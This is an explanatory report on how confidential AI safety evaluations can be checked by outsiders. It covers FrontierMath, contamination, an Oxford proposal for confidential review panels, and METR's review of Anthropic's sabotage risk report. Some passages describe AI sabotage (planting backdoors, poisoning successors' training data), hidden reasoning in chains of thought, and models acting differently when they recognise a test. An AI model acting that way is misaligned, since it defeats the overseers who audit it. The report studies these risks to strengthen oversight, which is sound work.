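# Controlled Review of Confidential AI Evaluations: Secure Hosts, Enclaves and Federated Reviewers

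## What is kept confidential in AI evaluations, and why outsiders need to check it

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The tester gives the model a set of prompts, scores the answers and reports a result. Developers and governments then use that result to support claims such as "this model refuses harmful requests" or "this model would not help anyone build a weapon". Much of the material behind such claims is never published. An *evaluation artefact* is anything a person would need to check an evaluation, including the prompts, the scoring rules, the code, the record of the model's answers and the model itself. In *controlled review*, approved outsiders inspect unpublished artefacts under confidentiality, then publicly report their findings but not the artefacts themselves.

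### The case of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced it in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a script checks the model's answer. Twelve problems are public and the rest are private, according to Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch had the problem writers sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or type them into online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong.

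In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25.2% on the FrontierMath benchmark, against a previous best of 2.0%. Many of the problem writers did not know that OpenAI had paid for the test. Meyer's *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* covered the dispute for Fortune on January 21, 2025. Epoch then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the statements and the solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. It also could not show the questions to anyone else without OpenAI's written consent, so a third party who wanted to check o3's score against the problems would have had to ask OpenAI.

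The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that the safeguard against training on the problems was a verbal agreement. Epoch's lead mathematician said he could not vouch for the score until Epoch had run the holdout test. This does not establish that OpenAI broke the agreement, and some later evidence suggests it did not. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, on problems whose solutions OpenAI held and on holdout problems whose solutions it did not. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the holdout. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the holdout, the reverse of what cheating would produce. Epoch found neither gap statistically significant. However, the samples are small. Ten percentage points on the easier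 tiers' holdout is about five problems, so a modest advantage from leaked solutions could easily go undetected.

Errors in the FrontierMath problems took longer to find. At launch, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, and in October 2025, in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. An AI-assisted review then flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, which Epoch disclosed on May 11, 2026 in a notice on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. For the corrected version, released on June 12, Epoch fixed 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. Model rankings stayed similar, but scores rose across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The published scores had therefore been too low for about a year and a half, and readers of the leaderboard had no way to notice.

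Secrecy did not cause these errors, since benchmarks written more openly have them too. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a 100-question benchmark that 49 mathematicians wrote in spring 2026. An AI review of their questions flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 mostly minor revisions and three removals. Later test runs exposed four more wrong answers, and in three of those cases the mathematicians adopted the answer given by the model GPT-5.5 Pro. But every contributor could read every question, and the group published all 100, so anyone can keep checking them. With FrontierMath, only the owner, the sponsor and the people they admit can do so.

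### What testers and developers hold back

FrontierMath measures mathematical skill, but safety claims usually rest on even more sensitive material. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, lists the artefacts that each kind of claim requires and the ones usually missing. Its example of a summary from a red team (testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses) is "no CBRN uplift above threshold", meaning the model gave no worrying help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To judge that claim, a reader needs the test protocol, its scope, the threshold and the reason for choosing it. According to the paper, developers almost never publish the protocol or the reason for the threshold.

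Publishing evaluation material can enable misuse, weaken security, breach privacy or create legal problems. Other reasons for confidentiality are to protect commercial secrets and to keep tests from being spoiled by exposure. The reasons vary by artefact, as does who can refuse to release it.

| Artefact | Usual holder | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and reference answers | The evaluator; also the developer, if it wrote or paid for the test | Models may train on them; some contain dangerous knowledge |
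| Scoring rules and thresholds | Whoever designed the test | Developers could tune a model to them; a rubric for a weapons question reveals the right answer |
| Judge settings (which model or person grades the answers, under what instructions) | Whoever ran the test | Developers could tune a model to the judge |
| Transcripts of the model's answers | The evaluator, and often the developer through its server logs | Harmful content; personal data; trade secrets visible in the model's reasoning |
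| Exact model version and run settings | The developer | Trade secrets |
| Weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) | The developer | Trade secrets; theft; misuse by whoever obtains them |
| Training data | The developer | Trade secrets; privacy; legal exposure |

The less obvious items in this table can change a score as much as the prompts do. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a bug in the scoring code of a widely used open-source testing tool, which marked only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference solutions correct. The researchers could find the bug because the code was public. Settings also matter. On the Leipzig questions, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of 100 with a tool for running code and 68 without it, because without the tool it used up its budget on repeated web searches. Transcripts can change how a correct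 answer is interpreted, since the score counts it as a success however the model reached it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, but Epoch's preliminary analysis suggested that it had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work.

### Contamination

The most common reason for hiding a test is to prevent contamination, in which the test's questions or answers enter a model's training data. The model can then recite answers instead of reasoning, and its score no longer measures ability.

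*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to detect benchmark leakage from the outside. Xu and colleagues measured how well 31 open models predicted the exact wording of problems from two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH, then had ChatGPT paraphrase the problems and measured again. A model that predicts the original much better than the paraphrase has probably seen the original. Each set has a training portion, which developers may train on, and a test portion. About half of the models seemed to have trained on the training portion, which Xu and colleagues consider acceptable if the developer documents it. Evidence about the test portion was thinner. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly predicted every sampled run of five tokens (words or pieces of words) in 25 of the MATH test problems, which suggests a leak without proving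 one. Comparing the two portions may also fail to distinguish a model that has seen both from one that has seen neither.

Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately leaked a test to small models by training them from scratch on ordinary text mixed with between zero and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set. With up to about ten copies, the models did roughly as badly as models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling. The gains vanished when they reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, which showed that the models had memorized the problems verbatim.

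Those thresholds probably do not carry over to commercial systems. The largest of the models had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the clean ones could solve almost none of the problems. The leaks were also in general training text, whereas a developer with a private test could train a finished model directly on it. The rewording check should carry over better because it compares a model with itself, but nobody can reword questions they have not seen. Another check is to search the training data for the test questions, but only the developer has that data. Vishwarupe and colleagues, citing a 2025 index of company transparency, write that no major developer adequately reports the overlap between its training data and its tests.

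Epoch has since tried a benchmark that does not depend on secret questions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski, 2026) presents 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, so no exact answer existed for a model to memorise and the questions can be public. This approach suits mathematics, but a test of whether a model refuses to explain nerve agents has no equivalent of an open problem.

### The dual confidentiality problem

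When an outside evaluator wants to run a secret test on a company's secret model, one side ordinarily has to reveal its secret to the other. If the evaluator uses the developer's API, the online interface through which customers send prompts to a model, the test questions arrive on the developer's servers in plain text. Running the test on the evaluator's own machines keeps the questions private but requires the developer to hand over the model's weights.

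Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, call this the dual confidentiality dilemma. Most of them work at Google or at OpenMined, an organisation that builds software for private computation, so they have a stake in a technical answer, but their account of the bind is hard to dispute. They know of no outside evaluator who has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights for the sake of protecting a benchmark. In practice the evaluator gives way. Developers can promise not to log the prompts, and a contract can forbid training on them, yet the evaluator cannot see whether the developer keeps the promise, and an honest company can still leak data into a later training run by accident. (Trask and colleagues overstate the record here. They cite Xu and colleagues for strong evidence of leakage in roughly half of the 31 models, when the finding for half of them concerned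 the training portions.)

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside testing of proprietary systems needs privacy guarantees for both developers and evaluators. They found current and proposed practices insufficient, with evaluators' privacy particularly neglected.

As a compromise over FrontierMath's holdout set, OpenAI received the 50 problem statements and Epoch kept the solutions. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer could still train on similar problems or pay mathematicians to solve these ones. Secure enclaves, hardware-isolated parts of a computer that even its operator cannot read, are meant to make such compromises unnecessary.

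### Four things "verify" can mean

Companies and reviewers both speak of verifying an evaluation, and the word can refer to at least four findings.

1. *Execution*: the stated computation ran. This version of the model, under these settings, received these prompts, and this code produced that score. Even careful testers slip here. Epoch disclosed in October 2025 that a bug had made it run GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort when it had meant to use high, a difference of two points on its standard set-up.
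2. *Rerun*: someone else repeats the test with the same artefacts and gets the same result, within the model's normal variation from run to run.
3. *Validity*: the test measures what its owner claims it measures. Anyone who had rerun the original FrontierMath would have reproduced the same depressed scores, because the faulty answers would have travelled with the test. A contaminated test has the same property.
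4. *Inference*: the conclusion follows from the result. Vishwarupe and colleagues separate descriptive claims (the model refuses 94% of a set of harmful prompts) from normative ones (the model is safe enough to release). No score turns into a normative claim without an argument about thresholds and about how people will use the model.

Claims that a model *cannot* do something are weakest in the inference from test results to conclusion. When Stump and colleagues had an outside firm test Claude Opus 4.7 on each Leipzig question 20 times, 15% of its attempts succeeded, but it solved 44 of the 100 questions at least once. In September 2026, newer models tried each question once, and four questions went unsolved. Weaker models had already solved two of those four in the 20-attempt round. A tester who tries a dangerous task once, sees the model fail and reports that the capability is absent may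 therefore be wrong, even if the record of the computation has no errors.

### Levels of access to the model

How much of this a reviewer can establish depends partly on how much access to the model the developer gives them. *Black-box* access allows a reviewer to send inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word, which Xu and colleagues needed for one of their two leak measures. *White-box* access adds the weights and all the model's intermediate computations. Trask and colleagues list work that requires direct access to the weights, including probing a model's internal activations, steering them to see how behaviour changes, and repeating a run offline to confirm its exact output. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Casper and others that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

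But these levels describe only access to the model, and a reviewer also needs other parts of the evaluation. A reviewer who has all of a model's weights but not the scoring rules cannot tell whether a reported score is right. To find the errors in FrontierMath, a reviewer needed the problems, the solutions and enough mathematics to see where they did not match, but no access to any tested model.

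## A proposed procedure for reviewing confidential safety claims

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed a procedure for checking safety claims when the evidence must stay private. They wrote it for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. There is no evidence that anyone has used the procedure, but it is worth studying because it specifies details that general calls for outside review leave open, such as who holds the files, how many hours the reviewers get and what happens to a claim that nobody outside can check.

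Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented paper. In it, researchers train a model called Frontier-7B to refuse dangerous requests, test it on 2,400 private prompts about CBRN weapons, and conclude that the model's help stays below a danger threshold.

### Listing the claims

The authors begin with a *claim inventory*, a list of every safety claim in their paper. Beside each claim they state its scope, name the artefacts a checker would need, request a level of disclosure, and declare anything that weakens the link between test and conclusion, such as a change to the model since the test. The invented paper has three entries:

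- Frontier-7B does not exceed the "medium uplift" threshold on the 2,400 private prompts.
- Training raised the refusal rate on a public set of CBRN prompts from 71% to 94%, a gain of 23 points (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 26.7).
- Ninety days of monitoring after deployment suggest no escalation in incidents.

Most authors at the conference would not need to write an inventory. The submission checklist includes a screening question on whether the paper makes a frontier safety claim, and Vishwarupe and colleagues expect authors to answer it in minutes. Authors who answer yes may need several hours for the rest. A model counts as frontier if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A paper is also covered, whatever the model's size, if it reports any test for CBRN uplift, autonomous cyber-attack, self-replication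 or strategic deception.

Frontier-7B, whose name suggests seven billion parameters, would probably fall below the compute threshold, but the CBRN test brings it under the rule. A developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by training a small but dangerous model, or by testing for weapons knowledge and reporting that there was none. An ordinary benchmark score stays outside the rule unless a paper uses it to argue that a model is fit for release, falls below a threshold or has adequate safeguards.

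*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury) audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and found only 21% directly verifiable from the information released with them. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol and missing access to the evaluation's context. Confidential review addresses the missing access, but model creators can fix the other two by writing more carefully, without a secure facility or non-disclosure agreement. The audit was a proof of concept with a custom rubric, so the 21% is a poor estimate for the industry as a whole, but it suggests that the inventory, the cheapest step in the procedure, would fix many of these problems on its own.

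Vishwarupe and colleagues seem to agree, since they call the inventory, the scope statement and the choice of disclosure tier the "minimum viable adoption". All three fit on the existing checklist in the first year, before any confidential panel exists.

### Stating the scope

Each claim carries a *scope statement* that gives the version of the system tested, the test environment, the components that were running, and the remaining uncertainty. The Frontier-7B paper tested a launch candidate, version 3.2.1, with its refusals relaxed and its other safeguards switched off. The tests ran offline, with single prompts and no agent software (the tools that let a model plan and act over many steps). The paper states that it did not estimate the error rate of the judge model that graded the answers. It also did not measure how deployment differs from the test, or control for the possibility that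 the model noticed it was under test. A claim without a scope statement counts as "scope-limited", however much evidence its authors disclose.

Critics could object that rerunning a fixed test reveals little about a system whose users, prompts and surroundings keep changing. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that the scope statement makes this uncertainty traceable but does not remove it. It does so in their example, where a reader learns from the statement that the result does not cover a version of Frontier-7B that can browse the web or run code.

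The same public scope statement reveals a problem that the invented reviewers overlook. The hypothetical paper's title credits refusal training with bringing the model's CBRN help below the threshold, but the model's refusals were relaxed before testing. A low score would therefore mostly reflect what the model knows and tell readers little about the effect of refusal training. Anyone could notice this without seeing the prompts.

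### Choosing a tier

Authors then request one of three tiers for each claim.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material misuse, security, privacy or legal risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute, the model version and instructions for a rerun | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | Release would add such a risk, and confidential review is feasible | The artefacts, privately, to a panel or approved auditors; a summary, reasons for the redactions and the reviewers' scope statement to the public | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
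| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and of why neither other tier is possible | Context only |

The public tier is the default. In the example, the refusal rate goes there, the 2,400-prompt claim goes to the controlled tier, and the monitoring claim goes to the restricted tier.

Restricted claims are subject to what Vishwarupe and colleagues call *right-scaling*, which requires authors to weaken a conclusion until the accessible evidence can support it. Authors may keep a restricted claim in the paper as background or operational experience, but they may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that the evidence supports release. A paper whose main empirical result depends on a restricted claim would not qualify as an empirical safety paper.

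The rule exists because readers cannot tell a sound hidden test from a broken one when the published claim reads the same either way. Good faith does not help much either. Errors in FrontierMath, for example, went undetected for a long time.

The drawback affects the most dangerous tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues give live CBRN uplift harnesses, the working set-ups in which testers measure how far a model helps with weapons tasks, as an example of evidence too sensitive even for a confidential panel. A fixed list of CBRN prompts, like the one in their example, can go to a panel. A developer with excellent evidence from a live harness would get the same treatment as a developer with none. That seems right for a scientific publication, where the purpose of the evidence is to let others check the claim. It is less clearly right for a government that can send its own staff to look, because the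 evidence would then not be beyond outside review.

Right-scaling also applies only to what a conference paper may conclude. A company could still release the model based on evidence that nobody outside the company had seen. The rule would apply to that decision only if a regulator or the company's board adopted it.

### Handing over the evidence

For a controlled claim, the authors send the artefacts to a *secure-review host*, an institution that guards confidential material and gives reviewers supervised access to it. Vishwarupe and colleagues have in mind bodies such as the national AI safety institutes, and the conference would match each claim to a host with the right expertise. The Frontier-7B package contains the prompts and their sources, the judge model's instructions and scoring rules, the threshold and the reasons for it, the score on every prompt, figures on the judge's agreement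 with human graders, instructions for accessing the exact model version, and recordings of the model's internal activity on a sample of prompts.

The host would follow these handling rules:

- Reviewers log in through authenticated channels, and the host keeps access logs that others can audit.
- Nobody makes local copies. Reviewers work inside the host's secure environment.
- NeurIPS, the host and every reviewer sign the same confidentiality agreement, with termination clauses tied to the paper's publication or rejection.
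- The host learns who the authors are, but the reviewers do not. They receive a de-identified package containing the artefacts, the claim inventory, the scope statement and a *provenance hash* issued by the host.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. Vishwarupe and colleagues do not specify which files the hash in their procedure covers. Presumably it would let a reviewer confirm that the package they have matches the one the host received. It would not show that the developer had used those files in the original test. A developer who sent a tidied version of the scoring code would get a valid hash for that version. Secure enclaves are meant to link the files to the original test.

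The de-identification, which is needed because NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, looks fragile. It may work for a university group, but few organisations train frontier models, and an expert who can query the model and read its grading instructions will often guess whose it is. If the blinding does hold, reviewers cannot step aside over a conflict of interest with authors they cannot identify, so someone at the host or the conference would have to check for conflicts.

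### The panel and its budget

The *confidential panel* is the group of qualified people who examine the artefacts. Vishwarupe and colleagues specify five to seven members on fixed three-year terms and limit the pilot to five papers per conference cycle. The panel meets twice each cycle, first after the initial reviews to judge whether secrecy is justified, and again after the authors revise. Ordinary reviewers still assess the rest of the paper.

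Review would take an estimated 40 to 60 panel-hours per paper, or 200 to 300 hours for all five papers. Shared across the panel, that is roughly six to twelve hours per member per paper. A panel that spent all 60 hours reading the 2,400 Frontier-7B prompts and answers would have 90 seconds for each. In practice the panel would have to read a sample and rely on the developer's own records for the rest.

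A single reviewer with the right expertise can approve a controlled claim if its artefacts contain nothing on CBRN uplift, cyber-attack, deception or systemic-risk thresholds. This could apply to a proprietary but harmless test pipeline. Frontier-7B would need the full panel.

### The adequacy statement and the label

The panel's public output is an *adequacy statement* of 200 to 500 words, which appears in the published paper. It records the tier the authors requested and whether the panel agrees with it, any caveats on particular claims, recommended wording about scope, the members who stepped aside, and the host. It does not reveal the artefacts' contents. The panel signs by role, without naming its members.

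In the example, the panel finds the claim about Frontier-7B "adequately supported within the stated scope" and attaches three caveats:

1. The judge model disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the authors did not carry that error into their threshold calculation.
2. The test used no agent software, so the claim does not cover agents.
3. Nobody tested whether the model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation.

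These caveats are specific enough for a reader to act on. But Vishwarupe and colleagues set no scale for what "adequately supported" means, and their list of required contents does not include what the panel did. A panel that reran the model on 300 prompts could publish the same sentence as a panel that read the developer's spreadsheet. Adding one line on what the panel ran, what it sampled and what it took on trust would let readers distinguish these checks.

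From the third year, each accepted paper would also carry a label: *Publicly Reproducible*, *Confidentially Reviewed* or *Restricted Claim*. The labels are modelled on the Association for Computing Machinery's badge scheme, which distinguishes artefacts that are available from those that reviewers have examined or validated. Authors who justify their tier poorly must revise. If they refuse the panel's decision to lower their tier, the conference reduces the strength of the claim in its published assessment and applies the *Restricted Claim* label. Authors who claim confidentiality in bad faith face rejection.

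### What an 8% judge error can do

The hypothetical panel treats the judge's 8% disagreement rate as one of three "minor adequacy gaps". Whether it is minor depends on how close the score is to the threshold, and the example gives neither a score nor a numerical limit. Apart from the 2,400 prompts, the 200-prompt sample and the 8%, the numbers in the rest of this subsection are illustrations made up for this report.

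Suppose the developer's rule is that no more than 5% of the 2,400 answers, or 120, may give real help towards a weapon. The judge model flags 72 answers, or 3%, and the developer reports that the tested model is below the threshold. If the judge misclassifies 8% of all the answers, it makes 192 errors. If every error is a dangerous answer passed as harmless, the true count is 72 + 192 = 264, or 11%, more than double the limit.

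Even in the best case, the true rate is higher than the reported 3%. The judge flagged only 72 answers, so at most 72 of its 192 errors were false alarms, and at least 120 were misses. With *m* misses and *f* false alarms, the true count is 72 + *m* − *f*, which is lowest when *f* = 72 and *m* = 120. The true count is then 120, or 5%.

The 8% is uncertain because it comes from about 16 disagreements among 200 answers. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 5% to 13%.

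| Judge's true error rate | Errors in 2,400 answers | Lowest possible true count | Highest possible true count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 48 (2%) | 192 (8%) |
| 8% | 192 | 120 (5%) | 264 (11%) |
| 13% | 312 | 240 (10%) | 384 (16%) |

The model meets the limit only if the judge's error rate is near the bottom of its range and a large share of the errors are false alarms. The table assumes that the human majority is right and that the developer drew the 200 answers at random. If the developer picked borderline answers for the sample, the judge would probably make fewer errors on the rest.

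A panel could check the claim without regrading every answer. Human graders would review the 72 flagged answers and a random 200 of the 2,328 that the judge passed. If they found no misses among the 200, the panel could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the passed answers, or at most 35, were dangerous. Adding the 72 flagged answers gives a total of no more than 107 (4.5%), so the claim would stand. A single miss would raise the upper bound to about 127 (5.3%), and the panel could not confirm the claim from this sample. At five minutes an answer, regrading 272 answers would take one person about 23 hours, around half of the panel's time budget for the paper. Using three graders per answer would exceed the budget.

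The example also contains a contradiction that a real panel should catch. According to the scope statement, the developer did not estimate the judge's error rate, yet its package includes figures on the judge's agreement with human graders, and the panel cites the result. Anyone who read only the scope statement would have thought the error was unknown, when the developer already had a number for it.

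### Reporting standards without a panel

A developer could report much of what the panel checks. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how developers describe tests of chemical and biological capabilities in the reports they publish alongside new models. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test addresses, how testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's best performance (*elicitation*), the results, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

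STREAM lets a developer omit a sensitive detail without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and the body provides a statement about it for the report. This is close to the controlled tier, but McCaslin and colleagues do not specify who the independent reviewers are or how they work. STREAM also rates only the reporting, so a claim with missing evidence scores lower but is not itself weakened. A report on a badly flawed test can earn full marks if it lets readers see the flaws, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

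STREAM would only partly have caught the judge-error problem. For full credit, a developer must state whether anyone compared the automated grader with human graders or another automated grader, and give a measure of agreement. The suggested measures include Cohen's kappa and Spearman correlation, neither of which separates misses from false alarms. A developer that never made the comparison can also get full credit by briefly explaining why. Version 2 would be better if it required developers to report misses and false alarms separately, at least for results near a threshold.

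*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied version 1, still the latest in October 2025, to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to one another, which left 23 to compare. For 16 of these, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full. No report met any of the other seven. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report. The sample is small and now old, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming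 more detailed.

One of their cases shows how a single missing detail can make an accurate result misleading. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. This suggested no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Scores on the easier format had probably reached their ceiling. Nobody concealed anything, since OpenAI had disclosed its format and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. Still, a reader without specialist knowledge would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

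Grading the reports also took more judgement than the rubric might suggest. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, then all three researchers met to resolve differences. They settled a few by majority vote before sending the results to the companies for comment. A confidential panel would have to make harder judgements, about validity as well as reporting, without a rubric and without readers who could check its work.

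*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), gives broader guidance. It is part of a series by members of an international network of government AI evaluation bodies. The post recommends that evaluators always disclose a test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limitations and statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends withholding dangerous datasets, the details of successful attacks on a model, and enough test material to prevent contamination.

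ISED sorts disclosure by audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments get more detail under controls, and the developer may get everything, including the vulnerabilities. For datasets too dangerous to publish, ISED suggests describing how the evaluators built and validated the data and perhaps adding made-up examples. It also warns that a judge model can skew results in one direction, and recommends that humans spot-check its grades and that evaluators report the extent of these checks. This advice addresses the right question about the Frontier-7B claim, but ISED sets no consequence for ignoring it and does not explain what a reader should conclude when trusted bodies have seen nothing.

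STREAM and the Canadian guidance could supply the contents of a claim inventory. Vishwarupe and colleagues designed their inventory to align with STREAM, and their proposal adds right-scaling.

### Would developers go along?

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that companies have reason to keep submitting to NeurIPS even if they dislike the rules and could publish elsewhere. Companies send their most significant technical work there, they say, because peer review gives it a standing that a corporate report lacks, and regulators notice the difference. Companies already mix public reporting, redaction and disclosure to trusted parties, so they would mostly have to put existing practice into a common format. The paper also argues that a company's inability to share its evidence even with a confidential panel "is information about the claim".

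This answer works for claims that companies want to publish as research, but not for claims that accompany a product launch. The three documents that Reed and colleagues graded were all company reports, which no conference reviews, and a company that never submits a claim to NeurIPS never reveals whether the claim could have passed. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this limit, since they aim their proposal at claims whose authors want the legitimacy of peer review. They also invite two other large conferences, ICML and ICLR, to adopt the same rules, which would make it harder to shop among conferences for looser rules but would not affect claims published on company websites.

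### Could authors game the tiers?

Authors might request the controlled tier to avoid publishing harmless material, or the restricted tier to avoid review altogether. Ordinary reviewers therefore check the choice of tier on submission, and an unsupported request for the restricted tier counts as non-compliance. The panel then judges whether the artefacts are sensitive enough to justify secrecy, and can move a claim to the public tier. Restricted claims also lose their force as evidence, so authors gain little by using that tier to avoid review.

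The checks are weaker against two other manoeuvres. First, a paper can report only a plain refusal rate and draw no conclusion from it, leaving the company to announce that the model is safe. The automatic trigger for CBRN, cyber, self-replication and deception tests would not catch this, because the refusal rate is measured on ordinary harmful prompts. Second, authors decide what goes into the package. A panel can't ask for a file it doesn't know exists, and a developer that ran the test five times and submitted the most favourable run would leave little trace. If the inventory had to list every run of the test, a developer that left some out would at least be making a false statement.

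### Does a conference have the capacity?

Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that NeurIPS has neither the secure facilities nor the legal agreements for confidential review. They propose using the facilities of hosts that already handle sensitive material and capping the pilot at five papers. If more papers qualified, senior organisers would give full panels to the claims with the most influence on policy and send the rest to single reviewers or to a host's own evaluation team. But the proposal also requires a full panel for every claim involving CBRN or cyber-attack content, so if six such papers qualified in one cycle, the organisers would have to break either that rule or the cap.

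A shortage of qualified reviewers may limit the procedure more than money does. Reviewing fifty papers, for example, would take 2,000 to 3,000 panel-hours and ten panels of the proposed size, or 50 to 70 members. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the pool of qualified reviewers as small and partly overlapping with the companies under review. Their estimates of the hours needed are not based on a pilot, and the Frontier-7B arithmetic suggests that they are too low for any claim close to its threshold.

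The conference's ordinary reviewers also have little time to spare. In 2026 the position paper track alone received 969 submissions. Its chairs described peer review as an "already-strained system" and announced that they would reject 178 of the papers without review for breaking the track's limits on AI-written text (NeurIPS, 2026). The first-year checklist would add work for these reviewers too, but only on papers that make frontier safety claims.

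### Adoption

Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote their proposal for the 2026 NeurIPS position-paper track. According to the track's call for papers, decisions were due on September 24, 2026, but the paper's acceptance is unconfirmed. Acceptance would mean that reviewers found the argument rigorous and worth debating, but it would not commit the conference to acting on it. The track does not require its authors to fill in the checklist that the proposal would extend.

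There is no evidence that NeurIPS has adopted the inventory, the tiers or the panel. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, for years the main venue for studies that try to reproduce published results, would become an official track in 2026. Entrants can work only with what the original authors make available, so the track gives them no access to confidential prompts, transcripts or weights.

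## What outside reviewers have been allowed to see

Outsiders have already reviewed unpublished safety evidence under private agreements with AI companies, with no conference organising the reviews. A few have published enough about their access to allow a comparison. The fullest accounts come from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do when they act on their own.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a scale for rating such work, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's word and examine more of the company. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors depend on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a view of risks across the whole company. At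 AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones, and they consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Three of the paper's co-authors work at METR, so the scale's creators overlap with the reviewers.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

In summer 2025, Anthropic drafted a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic gave the draft to a small METR team on August 20, and METR published its conclusions on October 28.

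According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team. METR also saw sample data from tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that the model stayed below a capability threshold.

These documents did not contain everything METR needed to know. For example, a reviewer who reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) has to assume that the developer did not train the model to make that reasoning look innocent. METR asked Anthropic to confirm or deny ten such assumptions. It published the questions, but Anthropic's answers remain confidential.

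METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication METR had completed only one interview, and it found no substantial inconsistency. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good because staff could contradict a company that gave false answers.

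The checklist did expose one mistake. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction was relevant to METR's main disagreement, that Opus 4 might have learned to reason towards bad ends without writing it down. METR thought this unlikely and still agreed that the risk was very low. This kind of exchange would be harder for the reviewers in the Oxford proposal, who would not know whose work they were reading.

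Anthropic explained how it had estimated the growth between models in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.

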